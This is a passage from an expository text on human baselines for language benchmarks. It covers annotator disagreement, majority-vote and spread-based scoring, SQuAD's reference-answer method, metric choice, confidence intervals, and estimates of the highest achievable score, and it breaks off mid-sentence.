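El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, measured human scores on 16 datasets for testing embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and search engines use them to find relevant documents. Some of the datasets cover several languages, which makes 26 tests in all. They fall into four types:

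- Classification means giving each text a label, such as an emotion.
- Clustering means sorting texts into groups.
- Reranking means putting the most relevant documents first.
- Similarity means rating how close two sentences are in meaning.

People averaged 77.6 and would have placed fourth among the 13 models, the best of which averaged 80.1. The averages combine accuracy with three other metrics, so the 2.5-point difference is hard to interpret, and the individual tests are more informative.

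| Test | Agreement between two annotators | People | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in social media posts | kappa 0.39 | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Grouping arXiv papers | −0.001 (0 is chance) | 49.2 | 84.6 |
| English sentiment | kappa 0.24 | 77.5 | 95.5 |
| Grouping texts about cities | 0.91 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Ranking news articles | correlation 0.85 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Arabic sentiment | one annotator | 95.0 | 77.5 |
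| Arabic sentence similarity | one annotator | 67.5 | 40.9 |

(In their discussion of the emotion test, El Assadi and colleagues give the best model's score as 87.1, but according to their detailed results that is its average over four English classification datasets.)

On the emotion test, the two annotators agreed with each other on 52.1% of the posts, only slightly more often than they agreed with the key. Many posts fit more than one of the six emotions. The key labels "i am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous" as "fear", but "surprise" is just as reasonable. Other labels are plainly wrong, such as "joy" for a post that begins "i feel very cheated". The human score of 45.8 reflects both ambiguous posts and label errors, and the study did not separate their effects.

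An embedding model scored 75.4 in a type of test where researchers first train a simple classifier on labeled examples, using the model's numerical output as input. The classifier can thus learn how doubtful cases are labeled in the answer key. El Assadi and colleagues also gave nine language models, including GPT-5, the same instructions as people, and these models scored between 29.2 and 43.1, slightly below people. The obvious explanation is that the answer key follows patterns that nobody could guess from the instructions.

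On the arXiv test, two annotators each sorted 30 research papers into groups of their own choosing, and the answer key came from the categories on arXiv, a website for research papers. One paper, about learning from sound and video together, could go with papers on computer vision, audio or machine learning, depending on whether the annotator was sorting by method or by subject. The two annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance, so a score of 49.2 is weak evidence of how well they understood the papers.

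El Assadi and colleagues conclude that low agreement often signals a badly specified task, and that models which look superhuman on such tasks may only be reproducing patterns in the labels. This fits their emotion and arXiv tests, but not their English sentiment test. There, the two annotators had the lowest kappa of any classification test, yet all nine language models scored between 93 and 100 without labeled examples. The models could hardly have matched the answer key so well if the texts had no clear answer, unless they had memorized the key. More likely, the annotators made mistakes or understood the instructions differently. The best embedding model also outscored people on every ranking test, including those on which the annotators agreed closely.

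People beat the best embedding model on four of the 26 tests: sentiment in Arabic, Norwegian and Russian, and sentence similarity in Arabic. El Assadi and colleagues attribute this to cultural and contextual knowledge that the models lack. But language models did much better than embedding models on sentiment, and at least one matched or beat the human annotator in each of the three languages. GPT-5 Mini matched the Arabic annotator's 95.0, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the Russian annotator's 92.5, and GPT-5 beat the Norwegian annotator by 92.5 to 85.0. The human lead was larger on Arabic sentence similarity, where the best language model scored 57.1.

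The human scores are rough. Each test had only 20 to 50 items, with two annotators for English and one for every other language. The 95% confidence interval for the emotion score runs from 32.6 to 59.7. All the annotators were men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology. They were also co-authors of the paper, although they did not see the answer key or the models' answers while annotating. They could not find detailed guidelines for many of the datasets, so they wrote instructions based on the original papers. A larger and more varied group might agree less about emotions, or more if its members were trained.

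### Old benchmarks, new answers

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, checked the answer keys of ten benchmarks that test common sense and social understanding, eight of them from BIG-bench. They took 30 questions from each and recruited 240 people online, each of whom answered the questions from one benchmark. People used a slider from 1 to 100 to show how far they agreed with an option, instead of choosing one.

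On average, 63.5% of people agreed with the answer key on a question. On 80 of the 300 questions, fewer than half did. For example, the key's label for the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but most people found it supportive. Another question describes Jan, who searched the house because she was scared a robber could be there, and asks why she did this. The key's answer is "was afraid of criminals", but most people thought "be safe" and "secure" were also very likely.

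A later version of the study used nine of the benchmarks. Human scores ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on judging whether a comment is supportive. Participants also rated their confidence in their answers. On some questions about irony and fantasy stories, different people confidently gave opposite answers, so they were not simply guessing.

The 63.5% figure reflects several problems. Some of the keys are probably wrong, and some comments came from longer conversations that people could not see. Ying and colleagues distinguish ambiguous questions from badly worded ones that people interpret differently. People also answered with a slider. On a yes-or-no question, a rating of 55 counts as a full "yes", and 58% of all ratings were between 20 and 80. People might have matched the key more or less often if they had had to choose an option. Still, a model that scored 100% on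 these questions would give the less popular answer on more than a quarter of them.

### Sharpening the task

Researchers can respond to label variation by changing the task until people agree. They can write detailed guidelines, which raised agreement on hateful posts by about 20 points in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, or they can ask an easier question. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) first considered asking people which of two replies in a conversation was more reasonable. In pilot studies, people struggled to rank two replies that both made sense, so the researchers asked only whether a reply was reasonable. The new question is more reliable, but it can't show which of two reasonable replies is better.

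A third option is to remove the disputed items. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) did this in *NEPSEE* for a benchmark of sentiment in Nepali tweets. Two annotators separately labeled 5,614 sentences on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. They chose the same label for 49.5% of the sentences that neither was unsure about. They rarely took opposite sides (2.4%), but one used "neutral" much more often than the other.

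Baral and colleagues dropped the sentences on which the two annotators disagreed about whether the sentiment was positive, neutral or negative, and kept 3,189. They accepted either label when the annotators differed only in strength, such as "positive" and "strongly positive".

If one annotator's labels had been the answer key, the other would have scored 65.5% on the three-way question before the filtering. Both score 100% afterwards, because the filtering removed every sentence on which they disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, was 89.1% accurate on the test sentences. A chart with a human line at 100% would make the model look worse than people, although the annotators had disagreed on about a third of the original sentences.

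Accepting two labels also made the sentences on which the annotators had differed about strength the easiest in the test. On the five-point scale, Claude was right on 82.4% of the 375 test sentences with one accepted label and 86.2% of all 479, so it must have been right on all 104 sentences with two accepted labels. The same calculation gives 104 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 102 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

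Baral and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are higher than they would be on all the sentences, and that the benchmark does not test the line between neutral and positive well, which is where most of the disagreement was. A company would learn little from the benchmark about how readers would take a mildly positive tweet.

Strict definitions can have a similar drawback. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount an early debate over textual inference in which one side wanted precise rules about what follows from a sentence. The other side, led by the linguist Christopher Manning, wanted a task that came naturally to untrained people, since the aim was to model the inferences people make in practice. A rule could settle whether a person gliding with a parachute is "falling to safety". People who learned the rule would agree, but their answers would no longer show how people ordinarily understand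 the phrase.

### Scoring against the spread of answers

The alternative is to include the disagreement in the answer key. If 50 of 100 people choose entailment and 50 choose neutral, the correct answer is a 50/50 split, and a model scores well if the probabilities it gives the labels are close to that split.

Nie and colleagues measured closeness with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If p is the people's split, q is the model's, and m is the average of the two, then

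distance = √(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)), where KL(p, m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The sum runs over the labels, and the distance is zero when the splits are identical. For the parachute item, the distance is 0.44 for a model that gives entailment 99% and neutral 1%, and 0.07 for one that gives them 60% and 40%. Both models get the same score under ordinary accuracy because both give entailment the highest probability.

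| Average distance from the 100 labels | SNLI items | MultiNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| Second group of people | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Best model of 2020 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| A third for each label, every time | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the MultiNLI items, no model came closer to the split of human labels than a rule that gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. The most accurate models were not the closest, and nobody had trained them to match the split. A different group of people nearly reproduced the human split (first row), which shows that it is stable.

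This kind of scoring needs far more labels. ChaosNLI has 464,500, which would have cost about $23,000 at the highest average rate of $0.50 for ten items. Collecting that many is affordable when crowdworkers judge a few thousand short items, but not when only specialists can answer the questions.

Scoring a model against the split in people's answers also changes what a human baseline is. One person who gives one answer can't match a 50–50 split, so the baseline has to come from a group, and a different population may split differently. Chatbots are harder to score this way because they usually answer in words rather than probabilities. Researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but a model that consistently gives one reasonable answer will then score badly on a split item, even though a person who did the same would seem sensible.

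The most serious drawback of scoring against the spread of answers is that the key no longer separates mistakes from reasonable views. If 7 of 100 people choose the wrong label because they misread a sentence, a model has to give that label a probability of 7% to get a perfect score. Such mistakes happen often enough to matter, since the annotators in VariErr rejected about one in seven of the labels they had given to items from the same dataset. The problem is worse on questions of fact, where a model would have to reproduce common misconceptions. Ying and colleagues recommend this scoring method but exclude tests at the frontier of expertise for a similar reason.

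The better choice depends on what the benchmark is for. A test of whether a model can apply a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a test of whether it can predict how readers will understand a sentence needs the spread of readers' answers. Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels instead of only the majority label, even if only for a small part of the data. Others can then score models either way and see which answers in the key were decided by three votes out of five.

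## How many people's answers become one score

People who take a test to set its human baseline give different answers, and researchers have to turn those answers into one score. They can average everyone's scores, score the answer that most people chose to each question, or report the best person's score.

### Averages, votes and best individuals

Suppose five people answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each has an 80% chance of getting any question right, independently of the others. Their average score will be about 80%. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right, and the chance of that is

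10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

Suppose five people answer a 100-question test, and each has an independent 80% chance of getting any question right. Averaging their scores gives an expected human score of 80%, while taking the majority answer to each question gives 94.2%. The majority is right when at least three people are, which has probability 10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.942, where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick the three or four people who are right. The best of the five will typically score around 85%, purely by luck.

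Voting helps because people make different mistakes. If a question misleads most of them, the majority is wrong too. The average person scores 80% in every row of this table:

| How the mistakes fall | Majority of five |
|---|---|
| Every question is equally hard | 94.2% |
| One question in ten fools everyone, and people get 88.9% of the rest right | 89.0% |
| People get 35% right on a quarter of the questions and 95% on the rest | 80.8% |
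| All five people give identical answers | 80.0% |

In the third row, the majority is right on only 24% of the hard questions, so voting's losses on those cancel most of its gains on the easy ones. Voting also didn't help on the six WiC items that Declerck and colleagues tried out in Copenhagen. 52% of the votes matched the answer key, but the majority matched it on only three of the six items.

SuperGLUE's overall human score mixes these methods. It uses the average of four people's scores for WiC and the majority vote of five workers per item for RTE and BoolQ. If the WiC annotators' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five would have raised the human score on WiC from 80 to about 94, and the overall human score from 89.8 to 91.6. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because some WiC labels depend on how a dictionary divides a word's meanings, and careful readers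 will tend to get the same ones wrong.

A majority vote can get a perfect score even when the typical voter makes mistakes. On COPA, the majority of five workers was right on all 100 items sampled. If each worker independently got one item in ten wrong, this would still happen 42% of the time.

Smaller decisions, such as how many people vote and when their answers are combined, can also change the score. MultiRC's human score comes from a vote of four people, who can split two against two. If each person were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would tie on about 15% of the answer options. If a coin toss settled the ties, four voters would be no more accurate than three. For CommitmentBank, Wang and colleagues had workers choose from seven labels, converted each answer to one of three broader labels, and then took the vote. If the seven labels are a scale from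 1 to 7, with 6 and 7 counted as "true" and 3 to 5 as "unknown", ratings of 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 give "true" by this method. Averaging the ratings before converting them gives 4, which is "unknown".

A vote is a reasonable way to estimate what an attentive person would answer, because it removes many careless mistakes. But a vote produces a group's score, and a model usually answers alone. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to justify any human score that is neither the mean nor the same kind of summary as the model's score.

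Declerck and colleagues point out that researchers in other areas of AI have compared their systems with the best people. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and its quiz system Watson played the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Those champions had proved their skill beforehand, whereas the "best rater" on a benchmark is chosen by their score on the benchmark itself, which is partly luck. Researchers could remove the effect of this luck by choosing the best person on half of the questions and reporting that person's score on the other half.

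### How SQuAD scores people

For the first version of SQuAD, the researchers marked the second worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers, including the question writer's. Exact match and F1 both used whichever of these reference answers fit best. The researchers marked models in the same way, but with the second worker's answer as an additional reference. Suppose the question is who developed the theory of relativity, and the three workers answer "Albert Einstein", "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein", in that order. The second worker scores 0% on exact match and about 67% on F1, while a model that also answers "Einstein" scores 100% on both because it matches the second worker's answer.

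| | Answer | Reference answers | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second worker | Einstein | Albert Einstein; Albert Einstein | 0 | 0.67 |
| Model | Einstein | Albert Einstein; Einstein; Albert Einstein | 1 | 1 |

The model gets full marks for the same answer that lost the person at least a third of a point. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2019), a handout for students building SQuAD systems, uses the same two names to explain why extra reference answers make the scoring more forgiving.

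The disadvantage should be greatest when an answer could start and end in many places. Human scores on the *SQuAD* development set fit this pattern. F1 was 95.4% when the answer was a person's name and 93.9% for dates, but 84.5% for clauses and 82.4% for verb phrases. Longer answers may also be harder to find, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

Later datasets changed the method. *FQuAD* (2020), which introduced a French version, treats each of the three answers in turn as the human answer and averages the scores, so the result no longer depends on who answered second. Each human answer is still compared with only two reference answers.

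Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) noted that giving models an extra reference answer leads researchers to underestimate people. *CoQA*, their dataset of questions asked in conversation, therefore scores models and people against the same number of reference answers. With the three answers about relativity, this method would score a model's answer against each pair and average the results. A model that answers "Einstein" gets 1 against the two pairs that include "Einstein" and 0.67 against the other, for an average of 0.89. The method scores each person's answer against the other two, giving 1, 0.67 and 1, which also average 0.89. CoQA has four answers per question, so it uses sets of three.

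By this method, people had an F1 of 88.8% on CoQA, and the best model tested had 65.4%. After the original conversation, the researchers had other workers guess the first worker's answer to each question, then showed them that answer so that the later questions would still make sense. This procedure also raised the human F1, by 5.4% in a pilot. Even so, a correct answer could score zero against another correct answer if they had no words in common. When asked whether Jenny liked her new room, for example, one person might say "yes" and another "she loved it".

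### What SQuAD 2.0 changed

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired new workers to answer every question in the development and test sets, collecting an average of 4.8 answers per question. They took the majority vote to reduce the effect of careless workers. In a tie, they chose an answer over "no answer" and a shorter answer over a longer one. They wrote that the earlier method, which relied on one person per question, had probably underestimated human performance.

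| Test set | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| People, exact match | 82.3% | 86.9% |
| People, F1 | 91.2% | 89.5% |

People's exact match went up while their F1 went down, partly because about half of the questions in the new test have no answer in the paragraph. On those questions, saying there is no answer scores one point on both metrics and anything else scores zero, which brings the two scores closer together. Comparing human scores across the two versions can't show whether people find the new one harder, because the questions, the workers and the method of combining answers all changed at once.

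Voting on highlighted text can reject an answer that most people found, because they may highlight different words for it. Suppose three of five workers find the answer but highlight it as "Einstein", "Albert Einstein" and "physicist Albert Einstein", while the other two say that the question has no answer. If votes count together only when the words are identical, "no answer" wins with two votes, because each of the three highlights gets only one.

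### When one label is much more common

A human score also depends on the metric, especially when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose 10 of 100 sentence pairs have the same meaning and 90 do not. One person correctly labels 5 of the 10 "same" pairs and 85 of the 90 "different" pairs. Another answers "different" every time without reading the pairs. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but the first person's F1 score for the "same" label is 50% and the second's is 0%.

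| Metric | Person who reads | Person who always says "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 for "same" | 50% | 0% |
| F1 for "different" | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.44 | 0 |

Accuracy can't tell them apart. F1 depends on which label counts as the positive one, the label that a test-taker is supposed to find. Matthews correlation uses all four kinds of outcome:

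(a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here a and d are the numbers of "same" and "different" pairs answered correctly, b is the number of "different" pairs called "same", and c is the number of "same" pairs called "different". For the person who reads, the formula gives (5 × 85 − 5 × 5) / 900 ≈ 0.44. For someone who gives one answer to every pair, it gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

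On GLUE, the workers tested by Nangia and Bowman were about as accurate on MRPC (80.8%) as on the Quora pairs (80.4%), but their F1 was 86.3 on MRPC and only 59.5 on the Quora pairs. F1 is higher on MRPC because more of its pairs have the same meaning. According to *GLUE* (2018), the paper that introduced the benchmark, 68% of MRPC's pairs do, compared with 37% of the Quora pairs, though the Quora test set has a different balance from the training set.

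CoLA's human score of 66.4 is a Matthews correlation multiplied by 100, so readers who mistake it for a percentage of correct answers will think people did much worse than they did. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) notes that always giving the more common answer on CoLA's validation set yields 69% accuracy but a Matthews correlation of 0. On a set of extra test items that comes with SuperGLUE, people were right 88% of the time and had a Matthews correlation of 0.77.

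The choice of metric also affects SuperGLUE's overall human score. When a subtask has two metrics, Wang and colleagues average them before calculating the overall score, so MultiRC's 81.8 and 51.9 become 66.9. The overall human score would have been 91.7 if they had used only the 81.8 for MultiRC, and 87.9 if they had used only the 51.9.

### One hundred questions out of 3,245

BoolQ's test set has 3,245 questions, and people answered 100 of them. The majority answer was right for 89 of those, so the published human score is 89.0. A different random sample of 100 would probably have given a slightly different score.

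A confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. The Wilson interval for a share p of n questions is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.89 and n = 100, this is (0.909 ± 0.064) / 1.038, or 81.4% to 93.7%. ST-MoE-32B, a leading model of 2022, scored 92.4% on the whole test set. That is within the interval, so the sample is too small to show that the model would have beaten the same kind of majority vote on all 3,245 questions.

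The simpler formula in most textbooks, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when the sample is small or the score is near 100%. For COPA, where the majority vote was right on all 100 items, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the majority never errs. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on this theorem are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

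The same calculation can be applied to the other SuperGLUE subtasks where people answered only part of the test and the metric is accuracy:

| Subtask | Items people answered | Items in the test | Human score | 95% Wilson interval | ST-MoE-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | 89.0 | 81.4–93.7 | 92.4 |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | 100 | 96.3–100 | 99.2 |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | 93.6 | 91.1–95.4 | 93.5 |
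| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | 80.0 | 75.1–84.1 | 77.7 |

(Wang and colleagues list 300 test items for RTE, which is probably a misprint, since people answered 500.)

The model's score is inside all four intervals, so the choice of items alone could explain whether people or the model scored higher on these subtasks. That explanation does not apply to ReCoRD, where people answered all 10,000 test items and scored 91.7 against the model's 95.1. Declerck and colleagues also list MultiRC as fully covered, but Wang and colleagues note that its human score comes from a smaller version of the test set.

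Neither GLUE nor SuperGLUE reported confidence intervals with its human scores. Model scores often lack them too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes error bars as "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests.

Researchers can compare people and a model more precisely with a small sample if both answer the same items. Anthropic recommends such paired comparisons between models because they remove the effect of some questions being harder than others. If people miss 11 of 100 items and a model misses 8, including 6 that both miss, the model leads by three points. The standard error of that difference is 2.6 points, compared with 4.1 if they had answered separate samples of items. The lead could still be due to chance, but a larger one would be easier to confirm than with separate samples.

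### Different people, different score

The Wilson interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of people. Even if five people answered all 3,245 BoolQ questions, another five might get a different score.

When P people all answer the same N questions, the standard error of their average score is roughly

√(A/P + B/N + C/(P × N))

A is the variance in people's ability, B is the variance in question difficulty, and C is the remaining variance, from sources such as slips and lucky guesses. Adding more questions reduces the second and third terms but doesn't change the first.

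For example, if the questions are the mixture of easy and hard ones in the third row of the first table, and people's abilities have a standard deviation of five points, then A is 0.0025, B is 0.0675 and C is 0.09.

| People | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 100 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |

With five people, the standard error can't fall below 2.2 points, however many questions they answer.

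WiC is the only SuperGLUE subtask for which the range of individual scores is known. Its four annotators scored between 79% and 82%. If four equally able people each answered a separate set of 100 items, their best and worst scores would typically differ by about eight points by chance alone. The WiC scores are therefore no evidence that these annotators differed in ability, but four people are too few to show how much other people differ.

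The calculation is harder for votes by crowdworkers because each item can have a different group of five. A few workers may supply most of the answers, and the score then depends heavily on them. Readers can't judge this without knowing how many people took part, which many of the papers reviewed by Kang and colleagues don't report.

### Releasing the individual answers

Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers. Other researchers could then replace a vote with an average, try a new metric, or measure the gap between the best and worst annotators. With some information about the annotators, they could also study when and why people disagree. They could estimate how much the score depends on which people were chosen by recalculating it for many groups drawn at random from the same annotators. If the answer key were corrected, they could rescore the existing answers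 without hiring anyone.

One obstacle is that some benchmarks keep their test labels secret, to stop developers from training models on them. Publishing people's answers would reveal many of these labels. On WSC, people answered the whole test and the majority vote was right every time, so the majority answers would reveal every label.

The organizers could instead publish whether each person got each item right, without the answers themselves. For yes-or-no questions, this is enough to calculate averages, votes, the best individual scores and confidence intervals, and to compare people with models item by item. The organizers would have to calculate F1 and Matthews correlation themselves, because those also depend on which label was correct.

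## How high any score can go

Researchers can also use each annotator's answers to estimate the highest expected score any person or system could get. Many have instead measured how often two annotators agree and assumed that no system can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, as Gale and colleagues did for word senses in 1992. A single item on which annotators disagree is enough to refute this assumption.

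### One item under three scoring rules

Suppose 70% of people label an item A and 30% label it B. Two people chosen at random agree when both say A or both say B:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A program that always answers A matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. It beats the 58% without needing to understand the item any better than people do, because it always gives the more popular answer, while three people in ten give the other one.

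The program scores higher still if the answer key is a majority vote. By the same calculation as for the five test-takers earlier, a majority of five people chooses A 84% of the time, so the program matches the key that often. A sixth person from the same population matches it only 63% of the time. With 25 voters the ceiling is 98%, because the majority of a large group seldom differs from the more popular label.

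The answer key can also record how people's answers split, as in ChaosNLI. A common score for this is cross-entropy, −Σ p log₂ q, where p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the probability the model gives it. Lower scores are better, and the lowest possible score, reached when q equals p for every label, is 0.88 bits for a 70/30 split.

| | Match with a random person | Match with a majority of five | Cross-entropy with the split |
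|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen person | 58% | 63% | not defined for a single answer |
| Model that gives A 99% | 70% | 84% | 2.00 bits |
| Model that gives A 70% | 70% | 84% | 0.88 bits |
| Best possible | 70% | 84% | 0.88 bits |

By cross-entropy, a model that is almost certain of A does worse even than one that gives each label 50%, which gets 1.00.

### From one item to a whole test

When the key is a randomly chosen annotator's label, nobody can do better on an item than to give the most popular label. The unavoidable error on that item is 1 minus the label's share. Statisticians call the average over all M items the Bayes error:

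Bayes error = (1/M) × Σ (1 − share of the most popular label)

The highest expected accuracy is 1 minus the Bayes error, which equals the most popular label's share of annotators' answers, averaged over all items. If a majority vote sets the answer key, the ceiling is instead the average probability that the most popular label wins the vote. For cross-entropy, the best possible score is the average entropy of annotators' label distributions on each item.

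The four ChaosNLI items described earlier show how much these figures can differ. The table treats the shares among each item's 100 new labels as the true shares.

| Item | Split | Two people agree | Best score against one person | Best score against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Men at a bar | 56/44 | 51% | 56% | 61% |
| Headphones | 93/7 | 87% | 93% | 99.7% |
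| Pistols | 94/5/1 | 89% | 94% | 99.8% |
| Average | | 69% | 73% | 78% |

The best score against one person's label equals the share of people who chose the most popular label. This is never lower than the rate at which two people agree, because that rate is an average of the labels' shares, with each share as its own weight, and an average can't exceed the largest share. The two are equal only when everyone agrees or when the labels people chose are equally popular.

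Agreement still says a good deal about the ceiling. If there are two possible labels and two people agree on a share R of the items, the ceiling against one person lies between R and

(1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals the agreement rate, R, if people are either unanimous or evenly split on each item, and it is highest if all items are equally contested. The ceiling is therefore between 58% and 70% when the agreement rate is 58%, and between 90% and 95% when the rate is 90%.

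The highest possible score, like agreement, depends on the instructions. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful posts, the agreement rates imply a ceiling between 74% and 85% for people who gave personal opinions, and between 94% and 97% for those who had detailed guidelines. Label errors can lower the ceiling further.

### Systems that beat annotator agreement

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the source of the assumption that a system cannot score higher than the agreement between annotators. They quote six papers that state it without citing a source, and a professional literature search service found none either. The service also searched about 100 papers for counterexamples and found six, which report 20 systems that scored higher than annotator agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms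 in clinical notes, detecting lies in real trials, and spotting wrongly stressed syllables in the German of French speakers.

For these 20 systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median score 0.84. Some of the comparisons are unfair. One paper reports precision, which doesn't count what a system missed. Researchers also often compare a system's F1 with the annotators' kappa, although only kappa corrects for chance. That makes little difference when annotators mark phrases in a long text, where they would rarely agree by chance, but it can matter a lot for yes-or-no questions. The most convincing case is a contest to extract timelines from clinical notes, where a few systems scored above even the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator, who settled the final labels.

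Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results aren't noise because the systems' scores rise with annotator agreement (a rank correlation of 0.81). This is weak evidence, since they selected systems that scored above agreement, which would produce such a pattern by itself. For example, on a task where annotators agree at 0.9, a system counts as a counterexample only if it scores above 0.9.

Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers know how the labels were generated. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, gave each item a number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Simulated annotators said "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so an item with x = 0 got a "yes" half the time and one with x = 2 got a "yes" 88% of the time. Two annotators each labeled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical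 model learned from those labels. Then the model and both annotators labeled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators.

The formulas above predict both results. In this simulation, on average, about 67% of annotators choose the more popular label, and two annotators agree on about 59% of the items. (F1 is close to the plain agreement rate here because "yes" and "no" are equally common.) The model learned from inconsistent labels but still practically reached the ceiling, because the inconsistencies largely averaged out over 1,000 examples.

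### When models fall short

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They let one annotator say "yes" more readily than the other, made annotators more or less consistent, and gave them a second clue that the model couldn't see. In half of the runs, the model also answered at random in proportion to its probabilities, as the annotators did. The model beat the annotators' agreement on average in 46 of the 54 combinations of settings.

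Differences between the annotators increased the model's lead. If one annotator is lenient and the other strict, the model learns a standard in between, which is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

In all eight combinations where the model fell short, it lacked the second clue, and in seven of them it also answered at random. The model's 46 wins don't show how often real systems beat agreement, because Richie and colleagues chose the settings so that both outcomes would occur. But the failures suggest why older systems usually did worse. A program that only counts words, for example, can't use clues that depend on word order. Among the systems Boguslav and Cohen collected that scored below annotator agreement, the median score was 0.59 and the median agreement was 0.76.

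Today's models have far more of the relevant clues, but they can still lack unwritten conventions that annotators learned on the job. GPT-5 may have lacked such conventions on the NCBI Disease Corpus. Chatbots also lose points, as people do, when they answer the same question differently on different tries.

Ambiguous items lower both annotator agreement and model scores, so agreement predicts scores even though it doesn't limit them. Chance also links the two within a single test. When a simulated annotator happened to give the more popular label unusually often, that annotator agreed more with both the other annotator and the model. Across the 100 repetitions of the first simulation, the correlation between agreement and the model's score was 0.48. The link between agreement and scores, together with the poor results of older systems, may explain why so many researchers believed that agreement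 limits scores.

When models matched annotator agreement on older tests of how related two words are, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen concluded that those tests left no room for improvement and collected new labels for a test called SimLex-999. Richie and colleagues point out that the older tests might still have been useful. Even so, the effort wasn't necessarily wasted, because SimLex-999 measured similarity instead of relatedness.

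### Three annotators per item

To calculate a ceiling, researchers need to know what share of people would give each label, and many datasets have only three to five labels per item. Such small samples make people look more unanimous than they are. If 70% of people favor A, three annotators all agree 37% of the time and split two to one the rest of the time. On average, the leading label then appears to have a share of

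0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 2/3 = 0.79

| True split | Average share of the leading label, 3 annotators | 5 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 75% | 69% |
| 70/30 | 79% | 75% |
| 90/10 | 91% | 90% |

The estimated ceiling is therefore too high and the estimated Bayes error too low. Collecting more items doesn't correct this, because the bias is the same on each new item.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measures how much this matters for GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments with an average of 3.4 annotators each. It groups the dataset's 27 emotions and "neutral" into seven categories, then estimates the Bayes error in three main ways.

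| Method | How it treats the labels | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Takes the observed shares at face value | 0.258 |
| Mixture | Learns from all the comments which emotions people tend to confuse, and adjusts each comment's shares accordingly | 0.379 |
| NSB (named for Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek) | Starts by treating every degree of disagreement as about equally likely, then updates on the few labels it has | 0.391 |

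The highest possible score against a random annotator is 74% by the plug-in method and 61% by NSB. Inoshita's main test case, a classifier based on RoBERTa, had an error of 0.388, which is a score of about 61%. It could therefore still improve by 13 points according to the plug-in method, but not at all according to NSB.

To check the methods, Inoshita simulated 100 datasets with a known Bayes error of 0.261. With three annotators per item, the plug-in estimate was 0.072 too low on average and NSB was 0.064 too high. The true value lay between them in all 100 datasets. The mixture method was off by 0.001, but the simulated data had the kind of structure it assumes, so it may do worse on real comments. With five annotators, the plug-in and NSB estimates were still off by about 0.04.

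### Separating the ceiling from the scoring

Estimates of the ceiling can also be too high when researchers use the same labels to estimate it and to score the model. On the earlier 70/30 item, a program that always gives the majority answer of the item's three annotators matches those annotators 79% of the time on average, which is above the true ceiling of 70%. It matches a new person only 61% of the time, because the three annotators sometimes favor B.

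Inoshita therefore split each comment's annotators at random into two groups, used one group's labels to estimate the ceiling, and scored the classifier against the other group's labels. When a comment had an odd number of annotators, the extra one went to the ceiling group. The split prevents one person's mistake from affecting both figures, but it leaves only about two labels per comment for estimating the ceiling. On the test comments, the plug-in estimate of the Bayes error fell to about 0.20.

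Some disagreement comes from slips, which a better description of people's views would leave out. Inoshita estimated their effect as follows:

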